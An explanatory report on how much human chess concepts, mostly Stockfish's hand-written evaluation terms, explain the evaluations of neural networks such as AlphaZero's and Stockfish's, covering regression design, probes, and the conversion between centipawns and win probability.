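# Measuring how much of a chess network's evaluation human concepts explain: scale, overlapping terms and choice of positions

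## What it means to explain part of a chess evaluation

A chess program usually has two parts. A search works through possible continuations, and an evaluation function gives each position the search reaches a single number for how good it is for one of the players. For decades programmers wrote the evaluation function by hand, using human concepts such as who has more pieces, whose king is exposed and whose pieces have room to move. The strongest programs now use neural networks, which learn to produce the number from millions of positions and contain no labelled concepts. To test how well human concepts still account for that number, researchers compute the concepts for a large set of positions, fit a weighted sum of them to the network's output, and measure how close the sum comes. In this report, the concepts "explain" the evaluation only to the extent that this sum matches it.

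### The value output

AlphaZero, the program with which DeepMind mastered chess, Go and shogi through self-play, has a network with two outputs. One is a probability for each possible next move. The other is the *value output*, the single number the network gives a position without any search. Training pulls this number towards the results of finished games, which *Chess AI* gives as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, by shrinking the squared difference between result and prediction. The number with the smallest average squared difference from a set of results is their mean, so a well-trained value output v approximates

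v ≈ (+1) × P(win) + 0 × P(draw) + (−1) × P(loss) = P(win) − P(loss).

A value of 0.20 can therefore stand for 40% wins, 40% draws and 20% losses, or equally for 60% wins and 40% losses.

Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, added a neural network in August 2020. It gives scores in centipawns, nominally hundredths of a pawn. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. The network's output therefore approximates the score a search would return rather than the result of a game.

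### Evaluation terms

Most of the human concepts in this research come from Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation, which is a sum of *evaluation terms*, functions that each score one concept in a position. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) lists thirteen of these terms, seven of which matter most here.

| Term | What it scores |
|---|---|
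| Material | The pieces on the board, by type and location |
| Imbalance | Particular combinations of pieces, above all a pair of bishops |
| Mobility | The safe squares to which each piece can move |
| King safety | Weak squares and pawn shelter around the king, and the enemy's attacking chances |
| Threats | Attacks on the opponent's weak points |
| Space | Central squares that a side holds securely |
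| Passed pawns | The chance that pawns will promote in the endgame |

Most terms are differences, such as White's threats minus Black's threats. Each term also has a middlegame and an endgame version, which the engine blends according to the material left on the board. The engine then adds up the terms. Each has a weight of 1 because the programmers had already tuned the values inside the terms.

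A term is only one possible formula for a concept. Stockfish's mobility score, as *Giraffe* (2015) describes it, leaves out squares that a less valuable enemy piece controls, but another programmer might well count them. A finding based on this score may therefore not hold for mobility defined another way. Stockfish dropped its hand-written evaluation in version 16.1, in 2024, but researchers still use the terms as a ready-made list of human concepts, as in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026).

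### The regression

Write c₁(s), …, cₖ(s) for the scores that k terms give position s. A linear regression predicts the value output as

v̂(s) = b + w₁c₁(s) + … + wₖcₖ(s),

where b is a constant and the w's are the *fitted weights*. Ordinary least squares picks the constant and the weights that make the sum of squared errors over the sampled positions as small as possible. A fitted weight is the change in the prediction when one term rises by one unit and the other terms in the regression stay where they are. It depends on which other terms those are, so adding or removing a term can change every weight.

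In an invented example, a regression predicts an AlphaZero-style value output from three terms, each measured in pawns, and a constant of 0.02. In one position, the player to move is a pawn ahead and has freer pieces but a weaker king.

| Term | Score here | Fitted weight | Contribution | Standard deviation in the sample | Standardised weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | +1.0 | 0.15 | +0.15 | 1.6 | 0.24 |
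| Mobility | +0.4 | 0.20 | +0.08 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| King safety | −0.5 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

The prediction is 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.20. If the network's value output is 0.35, the *residual* (the value output minus the prediction) is +0.15. The cause might be a passed pawn, a tactical shot, or a straight-line formula that fits badly in positions of this kind. The residual alone isn't enough to tell which.

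Mobility has the largest fitted weight in the table, but mobility scores vary little from one position to the next, while material scores vary a lot. The *standardised weight* allows for this. It is the fitted weight times the term's standard deviation, and so gives the change in the prediction for a typical-sized change in the term. On that measure material counts for more than twice as much as mobility. Dividing each term by its standard deviation before the fit has the same effect. (Some researchers also divide by the standard deviation of the value output, which rescales all the weights alike and leaves their order unchanged.)

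One position has a residual but no explained share. That figure, R-squared, belongs to a whole set of positions:

R² = 1 − Σ(v(s) − v̂(s))² / Σ(v(s) − v̄)²,

where v̄ is the mean value output over the set. The denominator is the squared error of someone who ignores the board and always guesses the mean. A perfect prediction gives R² = 1 and the constant guess gives 0. On positions outside the fit, a bad enough regression can even score below 0.

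Suppose the value output in the invented sample has a standard deviation of 0.40, and so a variance of 0.16, and the squared residuals average 0.08. Then R² = 1 − 0.08/0.16 = 0.5, so the terms explain half the variance. The typical error, however, falls by less than a third, from 0.40 when always guessing the mean to about 0.28 (the square root of 0.08).

Regressing the hand-written evaluation on its own thirteen terms gives R² = 1 because the evaluation is their sum. When Pálsson and Björnsson fitted the same terms to the output of Stockfish's network, the terms explained less than 50% of the variance.

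### Prediction, credit and use

Explaining part of a chess network's evaluation can involve three separate questions that are easy to confuse: how well the concepts jointly predict the value output, how much credit each concept should get, and whether the network uses a concept in its own computation. Finding that the concepts explain half the evaluation doesn't show that material is the most important of them, and neither result would show that the network uses material to compute its evaluation.

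Regression answers the question about joint prediction directly. R² is the answer, for the given terms, positions and scale.

Dividing the explained variance among the terms is harder, because the terms overlap. If the three terms in the example varied independently, their squared standardised weights would add up to the variance of the predictions. The squared weights add up to 0.0576 + 0.0100 + 0.0036 = 0.0712, but the predictions have a variance of 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08. The other 0.0088 arises because the terms rise and fall together. For example, a player with more pieces tends to have more available moves. The data don't determine how to divide that amount among the terms. The Chessprogramming wiki warns engine authors that it is not always simple to keep evaluation features independent. To divide the explained variance, a researcher has to choose a rule, such as the Shapley share, which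 averages a term's gain in R² over every order in which the terms could be added to the regression.

The regression gives no evidence about whether the network uses a concept, because its only data are the concept scores and one output per position. Two networks with the same outputs on the sample get the same weights and the same R², whatever happens inside them. For example, one might compute something very like mobility, square by square, while the other responds only to how many pieces have left their starting squares. That number correlates with mobility in ordinary games, so the mobility term would get a positive weight for both networks.

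### Predicting a concept from the network

Evidence about the inside of a network often comes from running the regression the other way round. A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, that takes the network's activations (the numbers its internal layers produce on the way to the output) and predicts a human concept from them. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes on each layer of AlphaZero's network, with 16,384 activations per layer and a penalty that pushed most of the probe's weights to zero. For concepts with a continuous score they reported

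r² = 1 − Σ(c(s) − ĉ(s))² / Σ(c(s) − c̄)².

The formula has the same form as the one for the value output, but the denominator is now the concept's variance. For Stockfish 8's total score, r² passed 0.75 in the trained network, so a linear formula can recover more than three quarters of the variance of Stockfish's score from thousands of numbers inside AlphaZero's network. This does not mean that Stockfish's concepts account for three quarters of AlphaZero's evaluation.

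A probe's score for a concept can differ widely from the R² of a regression of the value output on concepts, so neither can be inferred from the other. Suppose a toy network stores both material and space in the layer under study but computes its value output from material alone, and the two vary independently across the positions tested. A probe for space scores 1, while regressing the value output on space gives R² = 0. Now suppose a second network's value output is the sum of ten independent concepts of equal variance, and the layer under study holds only that sum. Regressing the value output on all ten concepts gives R² = 1, but a probe for any one of them scores only 0.1.

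Something like the first case occurred in AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues could predict the imbalance term quite well from early layers of the trained network and much less well from later ones. When they predicted the value output from six Stockfish terms, imbalance contributed negligibly.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the concept. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating. The researchers kept the positions and the network's weights fixed and varied only the rating setting. Probes for 172 concepts were about 96% accurate on average, with hardly any variation between settings, while the share of best moves rose from 14.4% at the lowest ratings to 89.4% at the highest band they reported. The researchers had selected positions in which the prediction improves with rating,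 so the stable probe accuracy is more informative than the size of the rise. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that a network does not use a concept. In an image-counting network, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found internal states that changed the answer when the researchers swapped them, although probes recovered little of the count from them.

Testing whether a network uses a concept requires changing something inside it and checking whether the output changes. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, did this with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design. For several Stockfish 8 terms, they found the direction in the activations that strengthens the network's preference for moves that improve the term, then shifted the activations along or against that direction. At one late layer, weakening the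 preference for reducing the opponent's threats raised the share of chess puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, a much larger effect than random directions had. This is causal evidence about a direction tied to a Stockfish formula, but the network may represent threats differently.

One study examined puzzles where a middle layer of a chess network had the solution but the network's final choice was a different move. In 97% of these, the network's value output still rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network preferred, so even a complete explanation of the value output would not have explained those mistakes.

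Intervening on the board itself is also difficult, because changing one feature of a position can change others. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king. An experimenter who wants to remove only the chance to capture the queen cannot do so by moving the queen away, because that puts the king in check.

### Three choices before the fit

Regressing the value output on concepts avoids these difficulties because it requires less, but the results still depend on three choices the researcher makes before interpreting them. The first is whether to measure the value output in centipawns or expected score (win probability plus half the draw probability). The relationship between the two is nonlinear, so this choice can change both the weights and R². The second is how to divide credit among overlapping terms for the variance they explain together. The third is which positions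 to sample, which determines how much each concept varies and how much variance there is to explain.

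## Two studies that regressed chess networks on human concepts

Two teams made these choices differently at almost every step. McGrath and colleagues fitted human concepts to AlphaZero's value output at many points in its training and reported how the weights changed. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson fitted a longer list of concepts to the network in Stockfish 14.1 and reported how much of the variance the concepts explained.

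### AlphaZero's value output

McGrath and colleagues began with 100,000 games drawn at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human games. They removed duplicate positions, so that a common opening position counts once however many games pass through it. From the rest they sampled 100,000 positions to fit the weights and held out another 30,000 for testing. For each position they computed the concept scores and the value output. Their prediction was

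v̂(s) = tanh(b + w₁c₁(s) + … + wₖcₖ(s)).

The sum inside the brackets is the same as in an ordinary linear regression. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that is almost straight near zero and flattens towards −1 and +1, so a sum of 0.2 gives a prediction of 0.197 and a sum of 2 gives 0.964. Statisticians call a curve in this role a *link function*. The researchers chose tanh because the value output also lies between −1 and +1 and AlphaZero's network applies a tanh as its last step.

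They then fitted the weights by minimizing the total absolute error, Σ|v(s) − v̂(s)|, because they had found that squared error made the piece weights too low. They repeated the fit on saved versions of the network, called checkpoints, from the untrained network up to a million training steps.

One simple set of concepts consisted of five differences: the player to move's number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, each minus the opponent's. For this fit, the researchers kept only positions in which at least one difference was not zero. When all five are zero, the prediction is tanh(b) whatever the piece weights are, so these positions provide no information about the pieces' values.

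Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives piece values in pawns. Suppose a fit gives a pawn a weight of 0.20 and a knight 0.62, with a constant of zero. The knight is then worth 3.1 pawns. If a player is up a knight but down two pawns, the sum is 0.62 − 0.40 = 0.22 and the predicted value is about 0.217.

AlphaZero's piece values converged towards the textbook ones (3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen) after about 128,000 training steps. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) quotes similar values from a 2020 DeepMind analysis that also related piece counts to AlphaZero's predicted results: 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen.

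The other set consisted of six Stockfish 8 terms: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. The researchers divided each term by its standard deviation, so the weights are standardised. They left out passed pawns, which Stockfish 8 also scores, so any contribution passed pawns make to AlphaZero's evaluation must appear in the residual or in the weights of terms that vary with them.

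In the untrained network, no weight differed significantly from zero. The weights for material and space became significant first, at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility did so only after 8,000 steps, and grew substantially from 32,000 steps onwards. In the 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues reported a low weight for space and a small negative one for imbalance, which may reflect the overlap between imbalance and the other terms. In the 2022 journal version, which averaged over three training runs, the imbalance weight moved away from zero at 32,000 steps, but stayed very small and soon returned to about zero.

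This order has some independent support from Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, who studied games between successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, while the version at 32,000, which won all 100 of their games, evaluated it soundly. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he saw the main improvement in king safety. His account can't confirm the sizes of the weights.

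Neither the preprint's section on this regression nor the main text of the journal article reports how much of the variance in the value output the six terms explain, and this share can't be worked out from the fitted weights alone. For example, if we ignore the tanh, a concept with a standard deviation of 1 and a fitted weight of 0.3 in two invented networks contributes 0.3² = 0.09 to the variance of each output. If everything else in the first network's output has a standard deviation of 0.1, then R² = 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. With a standard deviation of 0.6 instead, as in the second network, R² = 0.09/(0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2.

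The published confidence intervals don't supply the missing figure either. They come from the spread across three training runs, with three samples from each, so a narrow interval means that retraining AlphaZero gives a similar regression weight, but the regression could still fit poorly. Outsiders can't easily calculate the figure because the researchers consider it technically infeasible at present to share AlphaZero's code, its network weights or the data they computed from the network.

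### Stockfish 14.1's network

Pálsson and Björnsson chose Stockfish partly because it still contained both a hand-written evaluation and a neural network at the time, so one program could supply the human concepts, the hand-written total and the network's score for the same position. They sampled 100,000 positions at random from a dataset that Leela Chess Zero had generated and that the Stockfish project listed as good training data.

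The network is small but, unusually, splits into eight sub-networks after a shared first layer. The number of pieces on the board determines which one runs, so a position with all 32 pieces and a bare endgame use different sub-networks. A regression with one set of weights for the whole game therefore approximates eight different functions.

The explained share of under 50% comes from an ordinary least-squares fit of the thirteen terms, with no link function. In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) describes the same result as "approximately 50%". He presents it as evidence that the network contains a substantial amount of knowledge that humans can explain, whereas in 2023 the two researchers took the low fit as a sign of considerable disagreement between the network and the hand-written evaluation.

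An R² near 0.5 is compatible with both descriptions, because there is no agreed threshold for calling a fit of this kind good. The figure is also uncertain, because the study's Shapley values for the network should add up to R² but instead add up to about 0.75.

The weights are easier to interpret here than in most regressions, because the researchers could compare them with the weight of 1 that every term has in the hand-written evaluation. The weights furthest from 1 were those for space, king safety and "winnable" (an adjustment that lowers the score in endgames that are difficult to win), and all three were below 1. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter when comparing the importance of concepts. If the network's scores were all 20% smaller than the hand-written ones, every weight would be 0.8, but each concept would still have the same relative importance in both evaluations.

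The low weight for king safety applies only to Stockfish's formula, and the researchers suspect that the network has a better way to evaluate king safety.

They also regressed both evaluations on the five piece-count differences. The piece values again came out near 3, 3, 5 and 9 pawns. They were slightly higher for the hand-written evaluation, especially for the queen, and slightly lower for the network. Pálsson infers in the thesis that the network gives more weight to other things, such as the position and activity of the pieces. That is possible, but the ratios alone don't establish it. If a knight's value falls from 3.1 to 2.8 pawns, the knight may have lost value or the pawn may have gained some, and the regression doesn't measure activity in either case.

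When the researchers analysed each phase of the game separately, the gap in value between pawns and the other pieces narrowed as the game went on. They attribute this to pawns mattering more in the endgame, where one extra pawn is often decisive. The hand-written evaluation showed the same trend, so it is not peculiar to the network. Because of this trend, a single value for a knight or a queen is an average over the phases in the sample.

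In another fit, they replaced the engine's material and imbalance terms, rather than adding to them, to avoid counting the same thing twice. The replacements were piece counts and simple features a beginner could check, such as whether a player has two bishops or controls an open file. With the other features held fixed, the network's score tended to be higher for a side that had the bishop pair, controlled an open file, had connected rooks, or whose opponent had doubled pawns.

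In the AlphaZero study, the imbalance term, largely a bonus for the bishop pair, had almost no weight, but a plain bishop-pair feature had a clearly positive effect in the Stockfish fit. This difference could come from the networks, the formula or the other concepts in the regression, so the AlphaZero result is weak evidence that the bishop pair doesn't affect AlphaZero's evaluation.

### The two designs side by side

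| | AlphaZero study | Stockfish study |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Checkpoints from three training runs | The network in Stockfish 14.1 |
| Target scale | Win probability minus loss probability, from −1 to +1 | Stockfish's own score, nominally in centipawns |
| Link function | tanh | None |
| Loss | Absolute error | Squared error |
| Positions | 100,000 from human games, plus 30,000 for testing; unequal piece counts only for the piece values | 100,000 from Leela Chess Zero data |
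| Concepts | Five piece-count differences; six Stockfish 8 terms | Five piece-count differences; thirteen Stockfish 14.1 terms; a set of simple features |
| Figure reported | Weights over the course of training | Weights, and an explained share under 50% |

The most obvious obstacle to comparing the two studies is that only the Stockfish study gives the share of the network's evaluation that human concepts explain, which is under half. The AlphaZero study's probe scores measure something else.

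Computing R² for the AlphaZero fit would not make the two fits directly comparable. Thirteen terms have a built-in advantage over six, because adding a term to an ordinary least-squares regression never lowers R² on the positions used for the fit. The scale and the positions also differ, which could raise or lower R². The use of 30,000 test positions hardly matters. A regression with thirteen weights and 100,000 positions can barely overfit, so testing the Stockfish fit on new positions from the same source should give nearly the same R².

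The weights can be misread in a similar way. King safety gained weight as AlphaZero trained, yet it had an unexpectedly low weight in Stockfish's network. These results don't show that AlphaZero's evaluation depends more on king safety than Stockfish's does, because the two studies compared the weight with different baselines. McGrath and colleagues tested whether it differed from zero, while Pálsson and Björnsson compared it with the hand-written weight of 1. A weight of 0.4 would count as high on the first test and low on the second, even before allowing for the different units.

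Piece values are the best results to compare between the two studies, because dividing by the pawn weight removes the unit of measurement. If a network's scores were twice as large, the pawn and queen weights would both double, and the queen would still be worth the same number of pawns. The division doesn't correct for the bend in the tanh curve or the difference in positions. Both studies still arrived near the textbook values, which suggests that the rough ratios don't depend on one particular design. This agreement is weak evidence about small differences, such as whether a bishop is worth 3.2 or 3.4 pawns.

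A proper comparison would use the same terms and the same positions for both networks, and put their outputs on one scale. Pálsson has published the code for the Stockfish work. Leela Chess Zero is the obvious substitute for AlphaZero, since anyone can download its networks.

### Regressions since 2023

No one appears to have published that comparison or repeated the thirteen-term fit on a newer Stockfish network. Sandmann and colleagues applied Stockfish's terms to Leela's moves. For each layer, they calculated how much the moves it favoured would be expected to raise or lower each term. Later regressions on Stockfish have had other purposes, and none of those described below includes a figure for how much of the network's output it explains.

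The closest successor is a 2024 experiment in Pálsson and Björnsson's *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*. They trained several versions of the Stockfish 15.1 network from scratch, each time withholding every position that showed a particular concept, and then regressed the output on piece-count differences. One network was trained without positions in which only one player had a queen. Its regression valued a queen about half a pawn lower than the regression for the network trained on all the data. A network trained without positions in which only one player had the bishop pair gave a lower value to the second bishop.

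This is some of the best evidence that fitted piece weights track something real about the network, because the researchers knew in advance what they had changed. Over 9,000 games against the normal network, the version without queen-advantage positions was also about 32 rating points weaker, and the version without one-sided bishop pairs about 22. However, the weights don't reliably show what knowledge a network is missing. Withholding one-sided knight pairs raised the second knight's value in the regression, and withholding rook pairs had little effect on the rooks' values.

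Two other projects had language models write the concepts. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025), the models wrote short programs that each turn a board into a number. Some added up the pieces. A more elaborate one scored each pawn by how close it was to promotion, with extra weight for passed pawns. The researchers converted Stockfish's evaluation from centipawns to a win percentage, then used the programs' outputs to predict it.

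They measured success by the typical size of the error and by the correlation between prediction and evaluation. The square of that correlation is an upper limit on R², the share of variance explained. If predictions correlate at 0.8 with the engine's evaluations, their R² on the same positions is at most 0.64, and it reaches 0.64 only if the predictions need no shifting or rescaling.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested whether motifs that generalise better to new positions also make better evaluators. Their motifs are yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the player to move is ahead in material. They fitted a regularised linear model (one with a penalty on large weights) to Stockfish's centipawn evaluation, using ten motifs at a time and 200,000 positions from strong human players' games on the website Lichess. On unseen pairs of continuations,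 models built from motifs that generalised better agreed with Stockfish more often about which continuation was better. The correlation between generalisation and agreement was 0.66.

An explained share from this sample would be hard to interpret anyway. Half the positions favoured the player to move by 125 to 250 centipawns, and the other half favoured the opponent by the same range. If the evaluations were spread evenly within each band, knowing which side is better would explain about 96% of the variance. The sample has no balanced positions, where it is harder to tell which side is better.

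Tang and colleagues defined a piece's value in a position as the change in Stockfish 17's evaluation, after a search, when the piece is removed, so their definition doesn't rely on regression weights. They trained networks to predict this value, using more than 12 million examples from grandmaster games. The best network was wrong by 78 centipawns on average when given only the piece's type, colour and square. Adding information about the rest of the board cut the error to 65 centipawns.

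In one of their examples, two black bishops stand on the same square, g7, in different games. The predicted value is 453 centipawns for the first, which is blocked by White's pawns, and 950 for the second, which supports an attack. A regression on piece counts gives both bishops the same weight.

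## Converting between centipawns and win probability

McGrath and colleagues fitted concepts to a number between −1 and +1, while Pálsson and Björnsson fitted them to Stockfish's score. No fixed multiplier converts one scale to the other. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains why: a player one pawn down can often hold the position, a player two down has usually lost, and going from ten down to eleven changes nothing.

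The conversion therefore needs a curve. Engine developers and chess sites have used several, which convert an evaluation of +1.00 to values from about 0.08 to 0.74 on AlphaZero's scale. The curves differ partly because they were fitted to games by different players and partly because what a centipawn means has changed. V denotes win probability minus loss probability, so the expected score is (1 + V)/2.

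### Lichess's logistic curve

The chess site Lichess analyses its users' games with Stockfish and turns each evaluation into a percentage:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × cp)) − 1).

With k = 0.00368208, the same curve on the win-minus-loss scale is

V = 2 / (1 + exp(−k × cp)) − 1 = tanh(k × cp / 2).

For an advantage of 100 centipawns, k × cp / 2 is 0.184 and V is 0.182, which Lichess would show as 59.1%. The label "Win%" is misleading because the percentage only makes sense as an expected score. At 0 centipawns the formula gives each player 50%, and if these were win probabilities, they would leave no chance of a draw.

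The constant comes from *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022). It started with the more than 87 million games played on Lichess in June 2022 and kept those in which both players were rated at least 2300 and the time control was eight minutes or more. Removing abandoned games, losses on time and very short games left 75,000 data points to fit. The fit had one free parameter, k, which sets how steep the curve is. The curve's shape was fixed in advance and is always steepest at zero, so the fit could not have shown a stretch around equality where the evaluation hardly mattered, even if the games had contained one.

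It also cannot show that players sometimes fail to win completely winning positions. University at Buffalo's *Value and Points Expectation* (2025) describes a fit to more than 100,000 positions from games between players rated about 2000. The expected score in that fit levels off at about 0.025 and 0.975, so a player in a hopeless position still scores the equivalent of about one win in forty games.

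### Leela's tangent

Leela Chess Zero's network has never worked in centipawns, but the standard protocol for connecting engines to chess software expects them, so the program converts its value for display. The conversion has changed repeatedly. In *Leela's pv score* (2018), Karlson Pfannschmidt quotes the first version from the source code, a logistic in the expected score p:

cp = −650 × ln(1/p − 1).

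A comment in the code explains that the developers could tune the 650 to match an engine such as Stockfish once the two were similarly strong. By April 2019, Leela Chess Zero's technical wiki gave a tangent instead, where Q is the value averaged over the search, from −1 to +1:

cp = 290.680623072 × tan(1.548090806 × Q).

Six weeks later the Leela Chess Zero wiki had new constants:

cp = 111.714640912 × tan(1.5620688421 × Q).

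The three formulas convert the same network estimate into displayed advantages that differ by a factor of up to seven. The table lists these advantages in pawns and includes the inverse of the Lichess curve for comparison.

| Expected score | Leela, March 2018 | Leela, April 2019 | Leela, May 2019 | Lichess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.30 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 1.10 |
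| 0.75 | 7.14 | 2.84 | 1.11 | 2.98 |
| 0.90 | 14.28 | 8.42 | 3.36 | 5.97 |
| 0.95 | 19.14 | 16.20 | 6.71 | 8.00 |

The tangent also behaves differently from a logistic when one side is winning easily. Halving the losing side's expected score from 2% to 1% adds 1.9 pawns to the evaluation on the Lichess curve and 12.2 on Leela's May 2019 curve (from 15.7 to 27.9). Kaufman (2019), in *Knight equals 48 pawns?*, reported that Leela showed about −48 pawns with one of White's knights removed from the starting position. Under the April 2019 formula, that corresponds to an expected score of about 1.2% for White, a reasonable estimate for a game between strong engines. For the same expected score, the May formula would give −24 pawns and the Lichess curve −12.

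Both tangent formulas were in use for a while. According to *Winning Percentage to Centipawns*, a blog post from August 2019, two major engine competitions still published the older formula that summer. A centipawn figure for Leela from this period is hard to use unless its source also gives the program version or the underlying value.

### Stockfish's separate curves for wins and losses

Stockfish's developers model wins and losses separately. For an evaluation x, the win probability is

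W(x) = 1 / (1 + exp((a − x) / b)).

A contributor to *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations* explains that the loss probability is W(−x), the win probability at the opposite evaluation, and that draws take up the rest. The parameter a is the evaluation at which the engine wins half its games. The parameter b sets how gradually the win probability rises, from 27% at a − b to 73% at a + b.

This form also roughly fits the win rates published for Houdini, an older engine. A reply to Kaufman quotes Houdini's manual, which gives win rates of nearly 50% at +0.60, 75% at +1.00, 90% at +1.50 and about 99% at +2.50. Setting a = 0.60 and b = 0.36 reproduces the first two and gives 92% and 99.5% for the others.

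Both parameters change over the course of a game. The first Stockfish model, from July 2020, made them depend on the number of moves played, because a +1 early in the middlegame is more likely to lead to a win than a +1 late in the endgame. The commit message (the developer's note attached to the change) appears in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020), one of a series of pages on a site that tests Stockfish's development builds. The current model uses material instead. It counts both sides' pieces at the usual values (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), which gives 78 at the start of the game. With t equal to this count divided by 58, the September 2026 version has, in the engine's internal units,

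a = −142.7t³ + 372.4t² − 340.7t + 415.2

b = 5.9t³ + 15.6t² − 30.6t + 69.6.

| Material count | Example | a | b | Win probability at an internal score of 304 | Draws at a score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | All pieces on the board | 283 | 71 | 57% | 96.3% |
| 58 | Queens and one pair of pawns exchanged | 304 | 61 | 50% | 98.7% |
| 17 | A rook each and seven pawns in all | 344 | 62 | 35% | 99.2% |

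An internal score of 304 corresponds to a much higher win probability with all the pieces on the board than in a rook endgame, so a single conversion curve for the whole game is already an average over positions with different amounts of material.

### How Stockfish's centipawn moved

Until late 2022, Stockfish calculated centipawns by dividing its internal score by 208, the endgame value of a pawn in the hand-written evaluation, and multiplying by 100. After Stockfish adopted a neural network, that divisor had little relation to the scores. The internal score at which the engine won half its games kept rising, from 237 in June 2020 to 348 in July 2022, or from 113 to 167 centipawns. According to the commit message in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), Joost VandeVondele therefore redefined the unit on 5 November 2022 so that 100 centipawns meant a 50% chance of winning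 from that position in self-play. Stockfish 15.1 was the first full release to include the change, and according to the Stockfish announcement, +1 no longer stood for the value of one pawn.

Under this definition, the developers must update the divisor whenever new networks or search changes shift the internal scores. Three of the updates below come from Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221120-0859* (2022), *Dev Builds » 20240121-1145* (2024) and *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026).

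| Date | Internal score for a 50% chance of winning | Displayed at the time as |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 237 | 113 centipawns |
| June 2021 | 240 | 115 |
| April 2022 | 279 | 134 |
| July 2022 | 348 | 167 |
| 20 November 2022 | 361 | 100, by definition |
| January 2024 | 345 (previously 328) | 100 |
| January 2026 | 385 (previously 377) | 100 |
| 1 September 2026 | 304 | 100 |

The last change is the largest since the redefinition. Robert Nürnberg, who made it, notes in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) that an evaluation previously shown as 78 centipawns would now appear as roughly 100. The commit changes only the displayed centipawns and probabilities, so the engine chooses the same moves as before. It gives no reason for the rescaling, but a new network that produces smaller numbers for the same positions would be enough to explain it. Stockfish 18, the latest release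 on the Stockfish blog in June 2026, predates the change, so researchers using that release and those using a current development build are working in different units, and their fitted weights will differ accordingly.

Pálsson and Björnsson's network is from Stockfish 14.1, which falls in an earlier part of the table. When that version came out in October 2021, a 50% chance of winning corresponded to somewhere between 115 and 134 centipawns.

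The redefinition also complicates comparisons between the human curves. *Lichess Game Analysis Model* dates from July 2022, before the unit changed. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* later repeated the fit with about 4,500 recent games from top-level tournaments, large open events and the chess olympiad, and found k = 0.007545, about twice the Lichess constant. The author attributes the steeper curve to grandmasters converting their advantages more often. If the newer analysis used a Stockfish version from after the redefinition, as seems likely, some of the difference comes only from the change of unit. If the same advantage went from 134 centipawns to 100, k would be multiplied by 1.34, and if it went from 167 to 100, by 1.67. Grandmasters' better technique would then account for a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 rather than 2. Lichess's help page still gives the 2022 constant,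 although its servers run the latest Stockfish.

Leela's developers adopted the new convention in July 2023 with a score called WDL_mu, on which +1.00 also means a 50% chance of winning (Leela Chess Zero, *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, 2023). They note +1.00 is about what White loses when a centre pawn is missing from the starting position, so the unit is again close to a pawn, at least in that position. Leela Chess Zero's *Releases* lists WDL_mu as the default from that version on, but a later release candidate returns to the centipawn score for old networks that don't predict draws separately.

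The developers describe Leela's and Stockfish's evaluations as directly comparable under this convention, which is true at 0 and +1.00, but the two scales can diverge in between because the engines expect different numbers of draws. Recent Leela networks give the starting position a draw probability of about 58%, while Stockfish's model gives a draw probability of 98.7% at an evaluation of 0. Users can set Leela to adjust its probabilities for the players' strength, but according to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* it does not do so by default.

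### The games behind the 2026 curve

The probabilities in Stockfish's model come from games the engine plays against itself on Fishtest, the system its developers use to test changes. Stockfish's *WDL model* describes a program that reads the game files and counts how often each combination of result, move number, material and evaluation occurs. In one example from the documentation, 668,132 positions at move 1 had full material and an evaluation of 35, and came from games that ended in a draw. A second program then fits a and b to the counts.

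For the September 2026 update, Nürnberg used 2,046,412 games played by versions from the second half of August, all between opponents of nearly equal strength. The games contained 109,147,283 positions, about 53 per game. Roughly 24% of the positions led to a win, 50% to a draw and 25% to a loss.

A draw rate of 50% is far below what two equal copies of Stockfish would produce from the normal starting position. The rate is lower here because the games began from UHO_Lichess, a collection of "unbalanced human openings", which are positions from human play in which one side already has an edge. According to the Stockfish FAQ, developers use such collections because top engines draw almost every game from balanced openings, so it takes a very large number of games to find out which version is better.

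The Stockfish centipawn depends on a sample of positions, because the parameter a is the internal score at which the engine won half of the positions in that sample. Suppose, with invented figures, that among positions with a score of 304, the engine wins 55% of those where its advantage came from the opening and 45% of those where it gained the advantage during play. If the two kinds are equally common, the average is 50% and a, the divisor, is 304. With more balanced openings, the second kind would make up more of the sample, the 50% point would lie above 304, and every displayed evaluation would shrink, even though the network would be the same.

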